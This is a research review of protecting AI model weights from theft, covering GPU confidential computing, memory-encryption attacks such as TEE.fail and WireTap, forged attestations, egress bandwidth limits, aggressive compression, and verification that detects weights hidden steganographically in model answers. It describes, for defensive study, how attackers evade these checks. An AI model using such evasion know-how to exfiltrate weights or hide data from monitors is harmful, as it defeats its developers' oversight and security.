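A large model needs several GPUs, which exchange data over fast connections that NVIDIA calls NVLink. A confidential virtual machine can use eight Hopper GPUs at once. Hopper encrypts data moving between the processor and each GPU but not data moving over NVLink, while Blackwell encrypts both.

Blackwell can also work without the bounce buffer. Two newer standards, TDISP and IDE, let the GPU read the virtual machine's memory directly while hardware encrypts the bus, which is faster because the data doesn't have to be copied into a buffer first. The processor, the GPU's software and any switch between the processor and GPU must all support this. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe it as already available in one passage and as a future feature in another.

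The product has lagged behind the design. NVIDIA (2025) listed Blackwell's B200 only as a single GPU with a bounce buffer in release notes from the same month as the white paper. According to the company's newer post on performance, servers with eight B200 or B300 GPUs now support encrypted NVLink. A developer therefore has to check the software release as well as the chip.

NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims that the following generation, Vera Rubin, extends the protected area to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors. Jain and colleagues point out that a model spread over several racks still sends data across networks outside that area, and that even one machine without the feature leaves a gap in the protection.

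For Hopper and Blackwell, the protection at each stage looks like this:

| Where the weights are | Encrypted? | What access rules have to do | Whom the developer trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage and network | Yes | Restrict who may use the key | Whoever controls the key service |
| Virtual machine's memory | Yes, in the memory chips | Separate programs inside the virtual machine | Intel or AMD, and the software in the virtual machine |
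| Bus to the GPU | Yes | Little | NVIDIA's driver and firmware |
| GPU's own memory | Apparently not | Keep out everyone else on the server | NVIDIA's chip and firmware |
| Links between GPUs | Blackwell yes, Hopper no | On Hopper, keep other devices off the links | NVIDIA, and on Hopper anyone who can open the server |

The cloud company barely appears in the last column, which is the technology's purpose. But the developer has to rely heavily on the processor's virtual machine, where the weights exist in usable form before they reach the GPU. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen publications on security flaws in these virtual machines, eight about AMD's version and four about Intel's. Intel and AMD can fix many such flaws with updates, but a developer has to install each update before someone exploits the flaw it fixes.

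### What the protection costs

Attestation takes place at startup, so it doesn't slow down individual requests. The continuing overhead comes from encrypting each instruction that starts work on the GPU and from slower transfers between the CPU and the GPU.

NVIDIA measured it on an HGX B300 server with Intel's TDX. The test model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, has 397 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each. Every answer was 1,024 tokens long, and the engineers varied the prompt length and the number of requests the server handled at once (the batch size).

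| Requests at once | Throughput lost, 1,024-token prompts | Throughput lost, 8,192-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

NVIDIA advertises that encrypted GPUs run at 98% of normal performance, but only two of the 14 results reach that figure. The average loss is 4.9% with short prompts and 2.8% with long ones. A developer that loses 5% of its throughput on 1,000 GPUs can recover it by adding about 53 more, which is a small expense if the weights cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce.

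With short prompts, the performance loss rose from 2.0% to 7.5% as the batch grew from 4 requests to 128. This is hard to explain, because NVIDIA says that small workloads lose the most performance, so larger batches should reduce the loss.

These figures also come from NVIDIA, which sells the GPUs, and from serving software that engineers had adapted to confidential mode. A company using older software might lose more performance. NVIDIA also recorded the delay before the first word of an answer, which customers notice, but left it out of its table. Jain and colleagues, citing two earlier studies, put the usual performance loss at 10–20% and say it is why most models run without this protection. They are promoting an alternative, so they have some reason to prefer the higher number. One of the studies they cite used the older H100, so their estimate and NVIDIA's may both be right for the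 hardware tested.

### Anthropic and Pattern Labs' design

NVIDIA supplies the parts, but a developer still has to decide where to keep the key and which program may receive it. The 2025 design by Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular) and Anthropic mostly covers these decisions. It is a reference design and includes no claim that Anthropic serves Claude this way.

The H100 load described above uses two TEEs, one on the processor and one on the GPU, and both hold the decrypted weights. In a simpler arrangement, only the AI chip can obtain the key, and the processor passes along data it can't read, so a flaw in the processor's virtual machine wouldn't expose the weights. The paper also describes attaching an ordinary chip to a protected virtual machine, but says this "is not airtight" because the weights then cross the bus unencrypted.

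The most convenient key service is the cloud company's own, which may already be able to check attestations. But using it leaves the developer open to the attack described earlier, in which an intruder edits the rules for using the key. The developer can instead run a key service on its own machine, which someone who has taken over only its cloud account can't reach. The developer would then have to build that service correctly and protect the connection to it over the internet.

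The strictest option is to run the key service inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves it. RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require this. This setup is awkward because some TEEs have no permanent storage and lose the key when they restart.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights. This seems unlikely to disrupt operations much, because a server loads a model once and may then run it for weeks. A thief who had taken over an account with permission to use the key would have to wait for one of the short periods when the service is online.

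The program that receives the key needs as much care as the key, because it can decrypt the weights and only its own code keeps it from sending them out. The paper recommends a small program that can load any model, contains no secrets, and can be inspected by both the developer and the cloud company.

Inspecting the source code isn't enough if someone can tamper with the tools that turn it into a working program. The paper cites a 2016 conference talk that showed that developers of one kind of TEE were downloading their build tools over an unencrypted connection. An attacker on the network could have replaced those tools to plant a back door in everything built with them. Attestation would not have caught this, because the developer would have recorded the tampered program's hash as the correct one.

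A reproducible build gives the same output, byte for byte, every time it is run on the same source code. The developer and the cloud company can each build the program and compare hashes, so a thief would have to corrupt both builds in the same way to go unnoticed.

With these protections in place, an administrator at the cloud company can no longer read the weights, but an engineer who can alter the approved program or the list of approved hashes can now release them. Those changes therefore need two-person approval as much as copying a checkpoint does.

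The design applies only to running finished models. During training, the weights normally sit unencrypted on the developer's own machines, where a thief could take them. For the riskiest models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest training inside a TEE too, or at least destroying every unencrypted copy once the protected copy is ready.

### CloakLM: shuffling the weights

CloakLM, by Jain and colleagues, is a proposed way to protect weights without special hardware. Unlike NVIDIA's approach, it trusts the server's operating system and software. It defends against someone outside them who obtains the raw contents of the GPU's memory or records traffic on the bus.

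Such a thief gets unlabeled bytes. On an ordinary server, those are enough to reconstruct the model, because serving software stores its layers in order, in long unbroken stretches. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters them across memory in 2-megabyte pages. Only the serving software has a record of where each page belongs. CloakLM also fills the bus with meaningless traffic, which slows anyone copying data over it.

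The researchers tested the shuffling on L40S GPUs with three models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. In a typical case, the share of the 8-billion-parameter model stored in unbroken stretches fell from 91% to 2%. They then attacked their own system by dumping the memory and trying different orders of the pieces until the model gave a known correct answer. They rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time with it.

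The delays were small. Shuffling took 1.5 to 3 seconds, and the extra bus traffic added 9 seconds to the smallest model's loading time and about 36 seconds to the largest model's. The system answered at normal speed as long as it reshuffled no more than once every 1,500 steps.

The failed attack is weaker evidence than it looks, because a thief might be able to rebuild the model without trying every page order. A 64-megabyte model fills 32 pages, which can go in 32!, or about 2.6 × 10³⁵, orders, too many to try one by one. But neighbouring pages come from the same layer and may have similar statistics, and an older published version of the model could serve as a guide. Jain and colleagues want rebuilding a model to cost more than training one, and an eight-hour test can't show that the scheme meets that standard. They also tested the bus attack only in simulation, on a small image classifier.

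CloakLM describes its aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy", so it is a sensible extra protection for GPUs without confidential computing. It doesn't help against the cloud administrator, who can take over the operating system that CloakLM trusts and read the true order of the pages.

### Tessera: decrypting the weights inside the chip

Weights are harder to protect when a phone or a car runs the model on its own hardware, because the thief may own the machine. Naskar (2026), in *Tessera*, showed how easy the theft can be on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and similar devices. Its processor and AI chip share the same memory. With administrator rights and no hacking tools, Naskar looked up where three small models were stored and copied every byte of their weights.

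Tessera would always keep the weights encrypted in that shared memory. An encryption circuit between the memory and the AI chip would decrypt 64 bytes at a time as the chip requested them, and the decrypted values would exist only briefly, in a small store on the chip. Naskar assumes the thief fully controls the operating system and can wire equipment to the memory. He excludes thieves who cut open the chip or disturb it with electrical glitches.

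The circuit generates a stream of random-looking bits, the keystream, from the secret key and the memory address, and combines it with the data by XOR, an operation that flips a bit wherever the keystream has a 1. The address matters. If two blocks M₁ and M₂ used the same keystream K, a thief could combine their encrypted forms and cancel it out:

(M₁ ⊕ K) ⊕ (M₂ ⊕ K) = M₁ ⊕ M₂.

Many models contain long runs of zeros. Where M₂ is all zeros, the result is M₁, so the thief can read those weights without the key.

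Using the address also makes the method fast, because the circuit can prepare the keystream while it waits for the memory to respond. On the Xavier, Naskar found that producing a keystream took about 17 nanoseconds and fetching data from memory took about 43. He projects from such figures that Tessera would lose only 1.6% of the memory's top speed.

However, nobody has built the chip. Naskar timed encryption software on existing processors as a stand-in for the circuit, and he calls his modelled speeds idealised upper bounds. The projected speed of about 22 gigabytes per second is far below the several terabytes per second at which a data-centre GPU reads its memory. Tessera makes a fair case that encrypted memory could work on small devices, but doesn't show that it could work on an H100.

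### Ascend-CC: taking the processor out

Ascend-CC, a research design that Dhar and colleagues published in 2024, addresses NVIDIA's dependence on the processor's virtual machine. It is for neural processing units, chips that do the same job as a GPU in AI work. It is designed to protect the weights even if the thief controls the processor completely. The AI chip itself controls which parts of its memory the rest of the computer can reach, so the weights don't depend on Intel's or AMD's protection.

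The processor still sends the AI chip its instructions, so a hostile processor could attempt a composition attack, combining permitted operations to copy out the weights. Ascend-CC therefore has the chip's firmware check that operations arrive in an approved sequence. Thiergart and colleagues consider the approach promising for SL5, though they don't say how much it slows a model down. It also still requires trusting the AI chip's firmware, since a flaw there would defeat both the memory protection and the sequence check.

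### What SL5 would require of the chips

Current commercial chips fall short of the draft SL5 standard in ways that a software update is unlikely to fix. Thiergart and colleagues object that Blackwell relies on the processor's TEE to isolate its memory and verify its code. They want the AI chip to control both, so that a fully compromised server can't override it. The chip would have to block the server's access to its memory before decrypting anything, and encrypt the results before restoring access.

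The draft also requires encrypted links between AI chips, which Blackwell offers but Hopper doesn't. Buyers would test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery, to confirm that the memory isolation works and that the chips reject unsigned firmware. These tests are a useful addition to attestation, which relies on the manufacturer having built the chip properly.

Composition attacks are harder to stop. Thiergart and colleagues propose checking sequences of operations, as Ascend-CC does, or merging many small operations into a few large programs that reviewers have examined for leaks. A developer could do the second without waiting for a chip maker, but the software would be more complicated. They list as an open question whether either method is practical for training, fine-tuning and studying a model's inner workings. Those jobs change constantly, so reviewers would have to keep examining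 new programs.

Physical attacks are a further gap. NVIDIA commits to resisting "basic" ones, such as a device that intercepts data on the bus or the processor's memory connection, but excludes sophisticated ones. Thiergart and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the gap when they say that commercial products exclude physical attacks. SL5 would require the AI chip to detect tampering wherever it holds unencrypted data and, if necessary, erase its secrets. Such features take chip makers years to develop, and the task force doesn't know whether suitable chips will be ready in time.

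## Physical attacks on encrypted memory: what the hardware does not promise

NVIDIA commits to resisting attacks from a device on the processor's memory connection, but keeping that commitment depends on Intel and AMD, whose circuits encrypt that memory. Neither company makes the same commitment. In 2024 and 2025, academic researchers published four attacks on this encryption, called BadRAM, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All four worked without breaking the cipher, because Intel and AMD do not provide certain protections on large servers.

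### Confidentiality, integrity and freshness

Confidentiality means that an outsider can't read what is in memory, and integrity means that the processor can detect changes to it. Freshness means that the processor gets the latest version of the data, not an old copy that someone recorded and put back. An integrity check alone accepts an old copy because the copy is genuine. A thief whose access had been revoked could therefore restore an earlier list of authorised users that still included him.

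Confidentiality can also be partial. Intel's and AMD's servers mix the memory address into the encryption, so the same data looks different at two addresses. But the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext (its encrypted form) until the key changes:

- Monday: "no" at address 512 → 8F3C
- Tuesday: "no" at address 512 → 8F3C

Someone who sees both ciphertexts and knows that Monday's data was "no" can work out Tuesday's data without the key. The cipher on the GPU bus uses a counter, which avoids this weakness.

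Ciphertext leakage matters most where the data has few possible values. Weights are a poor target because the cipher works on 16 bytes at a time, and 16 one-byte weights can take 2¹²⁸ combinations. Still, a timeline by the website Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that extracted model weights this way. Cryptographic keys are more exposed, because a program that signs with a key works through it in small pieces. A thief who obtains the right key may not need to decipher the weights.

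### Why servers lost the integrity tree

Intel once sold processors with all three protections. Its SGX technology, which predates TDX, protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. On PCs, SGX kept a counter for each block of protected memory and raised it with every write, so an old copy of a block no longer matched the counter. To stop a thief from restoring the old counter too, SGX protected the counters with further levels of counters, in a structure called an integrity tree. The few counters at the top were kept inside the processor chip, where nobody could alter them.

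As protected memory grows, the integrity tree needs more levels. Each level takes up memory, and the processor has to fetch more data to check what it reads. *TEE-based Key-Value Stores* (2025), a survey, puts the protected memory at no more than 128 megabytes on PCs and at 512 gigabytes on servers. A model with a trillion one-byte parameters is nearly 8,000 times the PC limit. According to *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), each extra level multiplies the memory the tree can cover by eight. The server limit is 4,096 times the PC limit, or 8⁴, so the tree would need four more levels.

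Intel therefore left the tree out of its servers. Software still can't tamper with protected memory, because the processor blocks access to it, but on these servers Intel doesn't guarantee integrity or freshness against an attacker who uses hardware. It guarantees confidentiality only if that attacker sees each ciphertext once, and not while the data is changing. Johnson and colleagues, who all worked at Intel, first published these limits in March 2021, more than four years before WireTap exploited one of them.

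The trade-off may not be permanent. *SecScale* (Sunny, Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2024) proposes letting the processor use data immediately and check it afterwards, which they say would provide freshness at server scale with a modest slowdown. It is a research design for future processors, so it can't protect existing servers.

### The four attacks

DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory, and most new servers use DDR5.

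| Attack | Processors | Memory | Access needed | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD EPYC, 3rd and 4th generation | DDR4, DDR5 | A memory module, or high software privileges if the module is unlocked | $10 |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel Xeon, 3rd generation; AMD with SEV-SNP | DDR4 | The motherboard, plus privileged software | $50 |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel Xeon, 3rd generation | DDR4 | The server | Under $1,000 |
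| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel Xeon, 4th and 5th generation, and Xeon 6; AMD EPYC, Zen 5 | DDR5 | The server, plus control of its operating system | Under $1,000 |

The BadRAM attack makes a memory module appear larger than it is, so that two addresses refer to the same memory location and one of them bypasses the access rules. AMD acknowledged in *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* that an attacker could overwrite the memory of a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP, the current version of AMD's SEV. AMD rated the flaw medium severity and released firmware updates. It also recommended modules that lock their size information, according to TechRadar's *AMD VM security tools can be bypassed*.

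Firmware can check for duplicate addresses when a server starts, but it will miss any that appear later. Battering RAM creates them on a running machine, using a small device between the processor and the memory. Intel acknowledged that this let the researchers read and write SGX-protected memory at will. AMD said that both confidentiality and integrity could be lost. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where some of the researchers work, said the attack shows that the hardware remained exposed after the software fixes for BadRAM.

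WireTap only reads memory traffic, so it exploits the repeated ciphertexts rather than the missing integrity check. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that researchers used the attack to extract the key that signs SGX attestations.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended this to DDR5 and to TDX. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine with a fully up-to-date security status. On AMD's Zen 5, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts. The lower cost makes little difference to an intelligence agency, but it means that an underpaid technician could afford the attack.

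Intel and AMD said all three 2025 attacks were out of scope. Intel declined to issue a public vulnerability number for WireTap or Battering RAM, and it kept the same position in its *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD announced that it planned no mitigations for Battering RAM (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, 2025) or TEE.fail (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Intel indicated to Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the encryption circuit in existing processors with an update.

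### A thief in the machine room

Newer processors hide even the ciphertext from software. When a program outside the protected area tries to read TDX memory, the processor returns a fixed pattern, according to a technical paper by Intel (2026). Zen 5 has a similar feature. A hacker who has taken over the operating system remotely therefore can't collect ciphertexts by reading memory, but a device attached to the memory connection still can, because it reads the data outside the processor, where this protection doesn't apply.

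The TEE.fail attack required both access to the hardware and control of the operating system. A burglar or a remote hacker may have only one of these, but the staff of a cloud company, whom confidential computing is supposed to keep out, can have both.

### A false machine that passes as genuine

Stealing an attestation key does more damage than stealing one machine's data, because the thief can then sign any statement about what a computer is running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design stops a thief who copies someone else's attestation, but a thief with the signing key can forge a new one that includes his own public key. The key service would then use that public key to encrypt the key to the weights, so he could decrypt it.

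The thief may not need to go near the developer's servers. He could buy a server of the same type, extract its attestation key at home and use it to pose as a protected machine to the key service. Guards at the developer's data centre can't prevent this, so the key service has to check which machine is requesting a key, as well as whether the attestation is valid.

The GPU's attestation doesn't solve the problem. Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's check with a genuine attestation from a different computer while running GPU work with no protection. They demonstrated the attack on a notebook-hosting tool and a front end for a language model, not on a developer's key service, and nobody has publicly shown the theft of a frontier model this way. But a service that relied only on the two attestations would apparently have the same weakness.

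A false machine could also obtain an access receipt, the signed record of a key release. The signature would be valid, but the receipt would wrongly show that the key went to an approved machine. The receipt might still help investigators identify the chip whose attestation key the thief used, because Intel's certificate ties each attestation key to a particular chip. It would not identify the computer that received the weights.

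*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's older, 3rd-generation EPYC processors (Milan) that extracts the secret from which each chip derives its attestation key. The attack doesn't require physical access, so a developer that accepts attestations from Milan processors can't rely on physical security to protect the chips' attestation keys.

### The dispute over physical access

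Intel and AMD have a reasonable case. They disclosed the limits, large cloud companies guard their buildings, and stronger encryption would slow down every customer. Intel adds that customers should understand how the platforms they trust are physically protected.

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) accepts that the attacks require physical access but argues that this is exactly the threat such technology is supposed to counter. Johnson and colleagues at Intel similarly wrote that cloud companies would like to tell customers that "you don't have to trust us to not reveal your data". A customer who relies on the company's guards and repair technicians to prevent physical attacks still has to trust the company.

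The critics are right about what customers need when weights are on rented servers. A developer who rents hardware can't audit the people who run it, as Jain and colleagues point out. The problem is worse abroad, where a government may be able to order a data centre to let its technicians past the guards. A developer that runs its models in its own building can accept the vendors' position more easily because it chooses the guards, but it still has to worry about its own staff and about false machines elsewhere.

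### Countermeasures and their costs

Some Intel processors can add an integrity check to encrypted memory. They store a 28-bit check value with each block, so a random alteration has about a 1 in 268 million chance of passing. The value is stored in space normally used for error correction, so the check adds no memory traffic, but Intel acknowledges that this makes the server less reliable.

The check helps against Battering RAM but doesn't prevent an eavesdropper from comparing repeated ciphertexts. It also contains no counter, so an old block returned with its old check value would probably pass. Intel lists the check for 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors but describes Battering RAM as specific to the 3rd generation, so owners of the machines on which researchers demonstrated the attack apparently can't use the check.

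A list of approved chips is more useful against machines posing as approved ones. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that the organisation running a server sign a certificate for its processor's permanent ID. The key service checks the ID in the attestation against the certificate and refuses any chip without one. If a thief forges an attestation with a key from his own server, the ID in it won't match the certified one.

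The comparison added about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests, or 36% of the normal verification time on TDX. This delay hardly matters for a server that seldom reloads its model. Sakurai works for a company with a confidential computing laboratory, so he has some stake in the idea, but he has published the code and the measurements.

Several other schemes do a similar job:

- Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let an owner vouch for its machines, but only those with Intel processors.
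- AMD lets registered cloud companies use an attestation key that identifies the company, for SEV-SNP only.
- Data Center Execution Assurance links the attestation to a separate security module, which takes roughly 300 to 550 milliseconds to respond.
- The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared public register of chips and their locations. Its checks can include a visit by a member or a tamper-evident radio tag, and additions need a majority vote.

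Sakurai argues that such measures are necessary because waiting for robust hardware fixes "is not realistic as of 2026". But they again require trust in the operator. A certificate shows who manages a machine, not whether every technician there is honest, and Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own servers. A supplier could also steal a server's key before delivering it, so he suggests resetting the relevant platform data on arrival where the processor allows it. If someone uses software to steal a key from a listed chip, as on EPYC Milan, the list offers no protection until the organisation discovers the theft and revokes the certificate.

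Guarding the machines is the larger expense. The draft SL5 standard requires that two authorised people always be present in the machine room, which would make it harder to attach a device unnoticed. If the room needs staff around the clock, the rule requires 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time jobs per room.

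## Limits on outbound data: slowing a theft after the read

A thief who gets past the guards, the approvals and the encryption has readable weights on a machine that still belongs to the owner. The read becomes a theft only when a copy leaves. A terabyte takes time to leave, and the owner can lengthen that time by limiting how much data the machines send out:

time to exfiltrate = size of the weights ÷ (compression factor × undetected outbound rate).

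The undetected outbound rate is how much data a thief can send out per day without raising an alarm. At 10 GB a day, sending out a 1 TB model takes 100 days, or 10 days if the thief first compresses the weights tenfold.

The delay helps only if somebody notices the theft and stops it in time:

time to exfiltrate > time to detect + time to respond.

If the owner reviews outbound traffic logs once a month and then needs three days to find and cut the right connection, a theft that would take 100 days will fail with most of the weights still inside. A 10-day theft will probably be over before anyone reads the logs, even if they record it equally well.

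The limit also has to cover the owner's total outbound data, not just each machine's. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a thief who takes control of 10,000 servers and leaks a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For a 1 TB model, each share is only 100 MB, so no server would come near a limit of 10 GB a day. The paper also notes that a leak lasting months or years may deliver a model that is no longer worth having.

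### Anthropic's bandwidth controls

In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had begun to limit the flow of data out of the environments that hold its model weights, using what it calls egress bandwidth controls. These were among more than 100 security controls it introduced around the launch of Claude Opus 4. Most of them followed established practice at other companies, but Anthropic described this one as more experimental. Its systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft, which could shorten the response from days to seconds.

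Anthropic called the controls preliminary and expected the limits to become low enough, over time, that even a thief who had otherwise thoroughly compromised its systems would struggle to finish the theft before being detected. That implies the limits weren't yet low enough in 2025. Anthropic's description of the controls doesn't include the limit, so outsiders can't put it into the formula.

In its longer report, Anthropic said it was still reducing the exceptions and bypasses to its security controls. Exceptions matter because a thief could copy out the whole model through a single fast connection that has no limit. To set the limits, the company had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which it says improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. It may eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection, and it regards the limits as preparation for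 that.

The security standard these controls are meant to meet does not cover states that specifically target Anthropic. It also does not cover insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. A bandwidth limit slows those thieves too, but Anthropic doesn't claim it would stop them.

### How far a thief can shrink the weights

Developers often compress models to make them cheaper to run, but usually no more than fourfold, because the compressed model has to work immediately. A thief can compress a model much further and repair the damage later with more training. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how much quality survives this in two small open Qwen2 models. They measured quality with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

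| Model | Bits per weight | Compression from 16 bits | MMLU score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | none | 56.5 | – |
| | 2.03 | 8× | 55.5 | 1.0 |
| | 1.15 | 14× | 54.9 | 1.6 |
| | 0.58 | 28× | 48.4 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | none | 70.5 | – |
| | 3.01 | 5× | 65.5 | 5.0 |
| | 2.26 | 7× | 61.2 | 9.3 |
| | 1.52 | 11× | 48.5 | 22.0 |

The smaller model lost almost no performance when compressed 14-fold, while the larger one lost nearly a third of its score at 11-fold. The comparison is unfair because the researchers trained the smaller model on a billion tokens to repair the damage from compression, but the larger one on only 50 million. A billion tokens is only about 0.01% of what the developer used to train the smaller model, so a thief could easily do that much training.

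Brown and colleagues suspect that larger models are easier to compress. They shrank the weights of Llama-3-70B about 160-fold with little numerical error, but they didn't run full evaluations. A small average error in the weights doesn't guarantee a working model, so their claim of up to 100-fold compression "with minimal trade-offs" goes well beyond their exam results. Compression also saves less when the weights are already stored at lower precision. A trillion weights at 8 bits each take up 1 TB, and reducing them to 1.15 bits shrinks the file sevenfold, compared with 14-fold when starting from 16 bits. That would still cut the 100-day theft to about two weeks.

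The paper also estimates how long a theft might take from a service roughly like GPT-4. The assumed model has 1.8 trillion weights and takes up 3.6 TB. The thief has broken into the server but can't carry anything out of the building, and the owner inspects all outgoing traffic, so the stolen data has to travel inside normal answers. At the upper end of the assumptions, the thief receives these answers through 200,000 fake accounts and can use a tenth of each answer for hidden data. Putting those numbers into the formula gives the following times:

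| What each account receives per day | Full weights | Weights compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same and 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The right-hand column is optimistic for the thief because it uses 32-fold compression, slightly beyond the harshest setting in the exam tests. The kind of output affects the theft's speed even more than compression does. Adding an image and half an hour of voice to the text speeds up the theft about a thousandfold.

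Brown and colleagues assume that the owner has a 0.1% chance of catching the thief each day. A thief who takes the full weights through text then has about a 0.2% chance of finishing undetected, compared with 83% for one who compresses them first. The daily chance looks too low, since it implies an average wait of nearly three years before detection. It also stays the same however much data the thief sends, a simplification the researchers acknowledge. An alarm triggered by unusual traffic would make fast thefts much riskier than they estimate.

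Researchers have tried changing the weights to protect them. One method trains a model so that its weights are harder to compress, but this made compression only 3–10% less effective, which would add at most a day to a 10-day theft. Another rearranges the weights periodically, without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. A thief can largely undo this by converting every piece to a standard form. The researchers easily recovered one layer this way, although recovering a whole model proved much harder.

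The paper favours the third defence, a hidden mark in the weights that records when and where a copy was in use. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second, and it remained readable after a modest amount of further training. It could help trace a stolen copy, but it doesn't slow the theft. The paper doesn't test the mark against a thief who tries to remove it, and heavy compression might damage it even if the thief doesn't know it is there.

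### Checking what the answers contain

An owner can't set the limit on outbound data below what customers need. If 100 million people each receive ten pages of text a day, the service sends out 3 TB daily, nearly as much as the 3.6 TB model. The owner therefore also has to check the answers for model weights. Simple filters can catch long strings of numbers, but they miss steganography, which hides data in the choice of ordinary words.

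Rinberg and colleagues propose checking answers by recomputing them. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the server picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore get the same answer. A separate, trusted server reruns a random sample of past requests and compares its tokens with those the customers received, since a thief has to change some of the tokens to hide a message.

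Honest servers produce mismatches too. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order a GPU works in depends on how busy it is. When two tokens are almost tied, the rounding can decide which one is chosen. The checking server therefore estimates how likely an honest run with that seed is to produce each token, and accepts the plausible ones.

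This limits how much information a thief can hide in an answer, whatever method the thief uses. A position where the checker would accept only one token can carry no hidden information, and a position where it would accept two can carry at most one bit (log₂ 2 = 1). In the researchers' simplified example, about one position in 50 has two acceptable tokens, so an answer can carry at most about 0.02 hidden bits per token. Without any check, the thief could choose from the model's whole vocabulary and send about 16 bits per token.

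The team tested the method on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method cut the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of the maximum. For a 1 TB model and roughly 1 TB of outgoing traffic a day, that lengthens the theft from about one day to more than 200 days.

The 200-day estimate leaves out compression, and sevenfold compression would shorten the theft to about a month. But the theft would be that fast only if every answer the service sends went to the thief. If the thief controls 0.2% of the accounts, as Brown and colleagues assume, and uses them about as much as other customers do, the theft would take 100,000 days (about 270 years), or nearly 40 years with sevenfold compression, either of which would make it pointless.

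Checking an answer takes less computation than producing it, because the checker can process all the tokens at once instead of one after another. Rinberg and colleagues put the efficiency gain at three to five times for short texts. The owner also doesn't need to check every message. If 1% of messages carry hidden data, about 460 random checks give a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and 12,460 checks give the same chance of including at least 100. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the size of the service. The larger burden is probably the separate server, which the owner has to protect from whoever broke into the first one.

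Rinberg and colleagues also suggest that unpredictable checks could deter thieves. They compare such checks to the panopticon, an eighteenth-century prison design in which inmates never know whether the guard is watching. They offer no evidence that the checks deter weight thieves, and deterrence requires accounts tied to real people who have something to lose.

### Alarms that go off too often

Rinberg and colleagues give their false-positive rate as below 1% in the abstract but as 0.01% in their list of contributions. If each token in a legitimate answer has an independent 1% chance of being flagged, 99% of 500-token answers will contain at least one false flag. At 0.01%, about 5% will, which is still far too many for a security team to investigate.

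The original paper let each company decide how many flags should trigger an alarm. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tried the simplest rule, an alarm at the first token that the method classes as dangerous. Warr, who works at Anthropic, co-wrote both papers. With sequences of 250 answers, the rule raised false alarms on at least 98% of the honest sequences. It also missed every sequence from the simpler of two attackers, who doesn't know the seed and uses only tokens the model ranks highly. The method classes those tokens as suspicious at worst, so they don't trigger the alarm.

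Their replacement adds up weak evidence over many answers. It first measures how often mismatches occur in traffic known to be honest, especially those that aren't near-ties, which rounding rarely explains. It then raises a running score when such mismatches become more frequent than expected. If future traffic resembles the honest sample, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below 1%, however long monitoring lasts.

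This test caught the simpler attacker in every sequence, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. An attacker who knows the seed evaded it much better by changing tokens only at near-ties. On Qwen3-32B, the test caught every such leak at 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it caught none within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token, because that model's honest mismatches are more frequent and hide the leak better. An owner must therefore measure each model and its serving software separately, before anyone compromises the server.

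The attacks in these tests also require the service to send token probabilities with its answers, because the thief's accomplice needs them to decode the message. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues note that Anthropic's interface has no field for these probabilities. Withholding them is an easy precaution, though a thief could probably still send data without them, but more slowly.

### Ways around the limit

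A technician who carries the weights out on a 1 TB drive doesn't use the network. Brown's and Rinberg's teams both exclude physical theft from their estimates. To prevent it, the owner has to rely on searches at the door and a second person in the machine room. An engineer with valid credentials could also copy a checkpoint from a training cluster to outside storage. Checks on the answers sent to customers wouldn't detect this, so the bandwidth limit has to cover research and training machines too.

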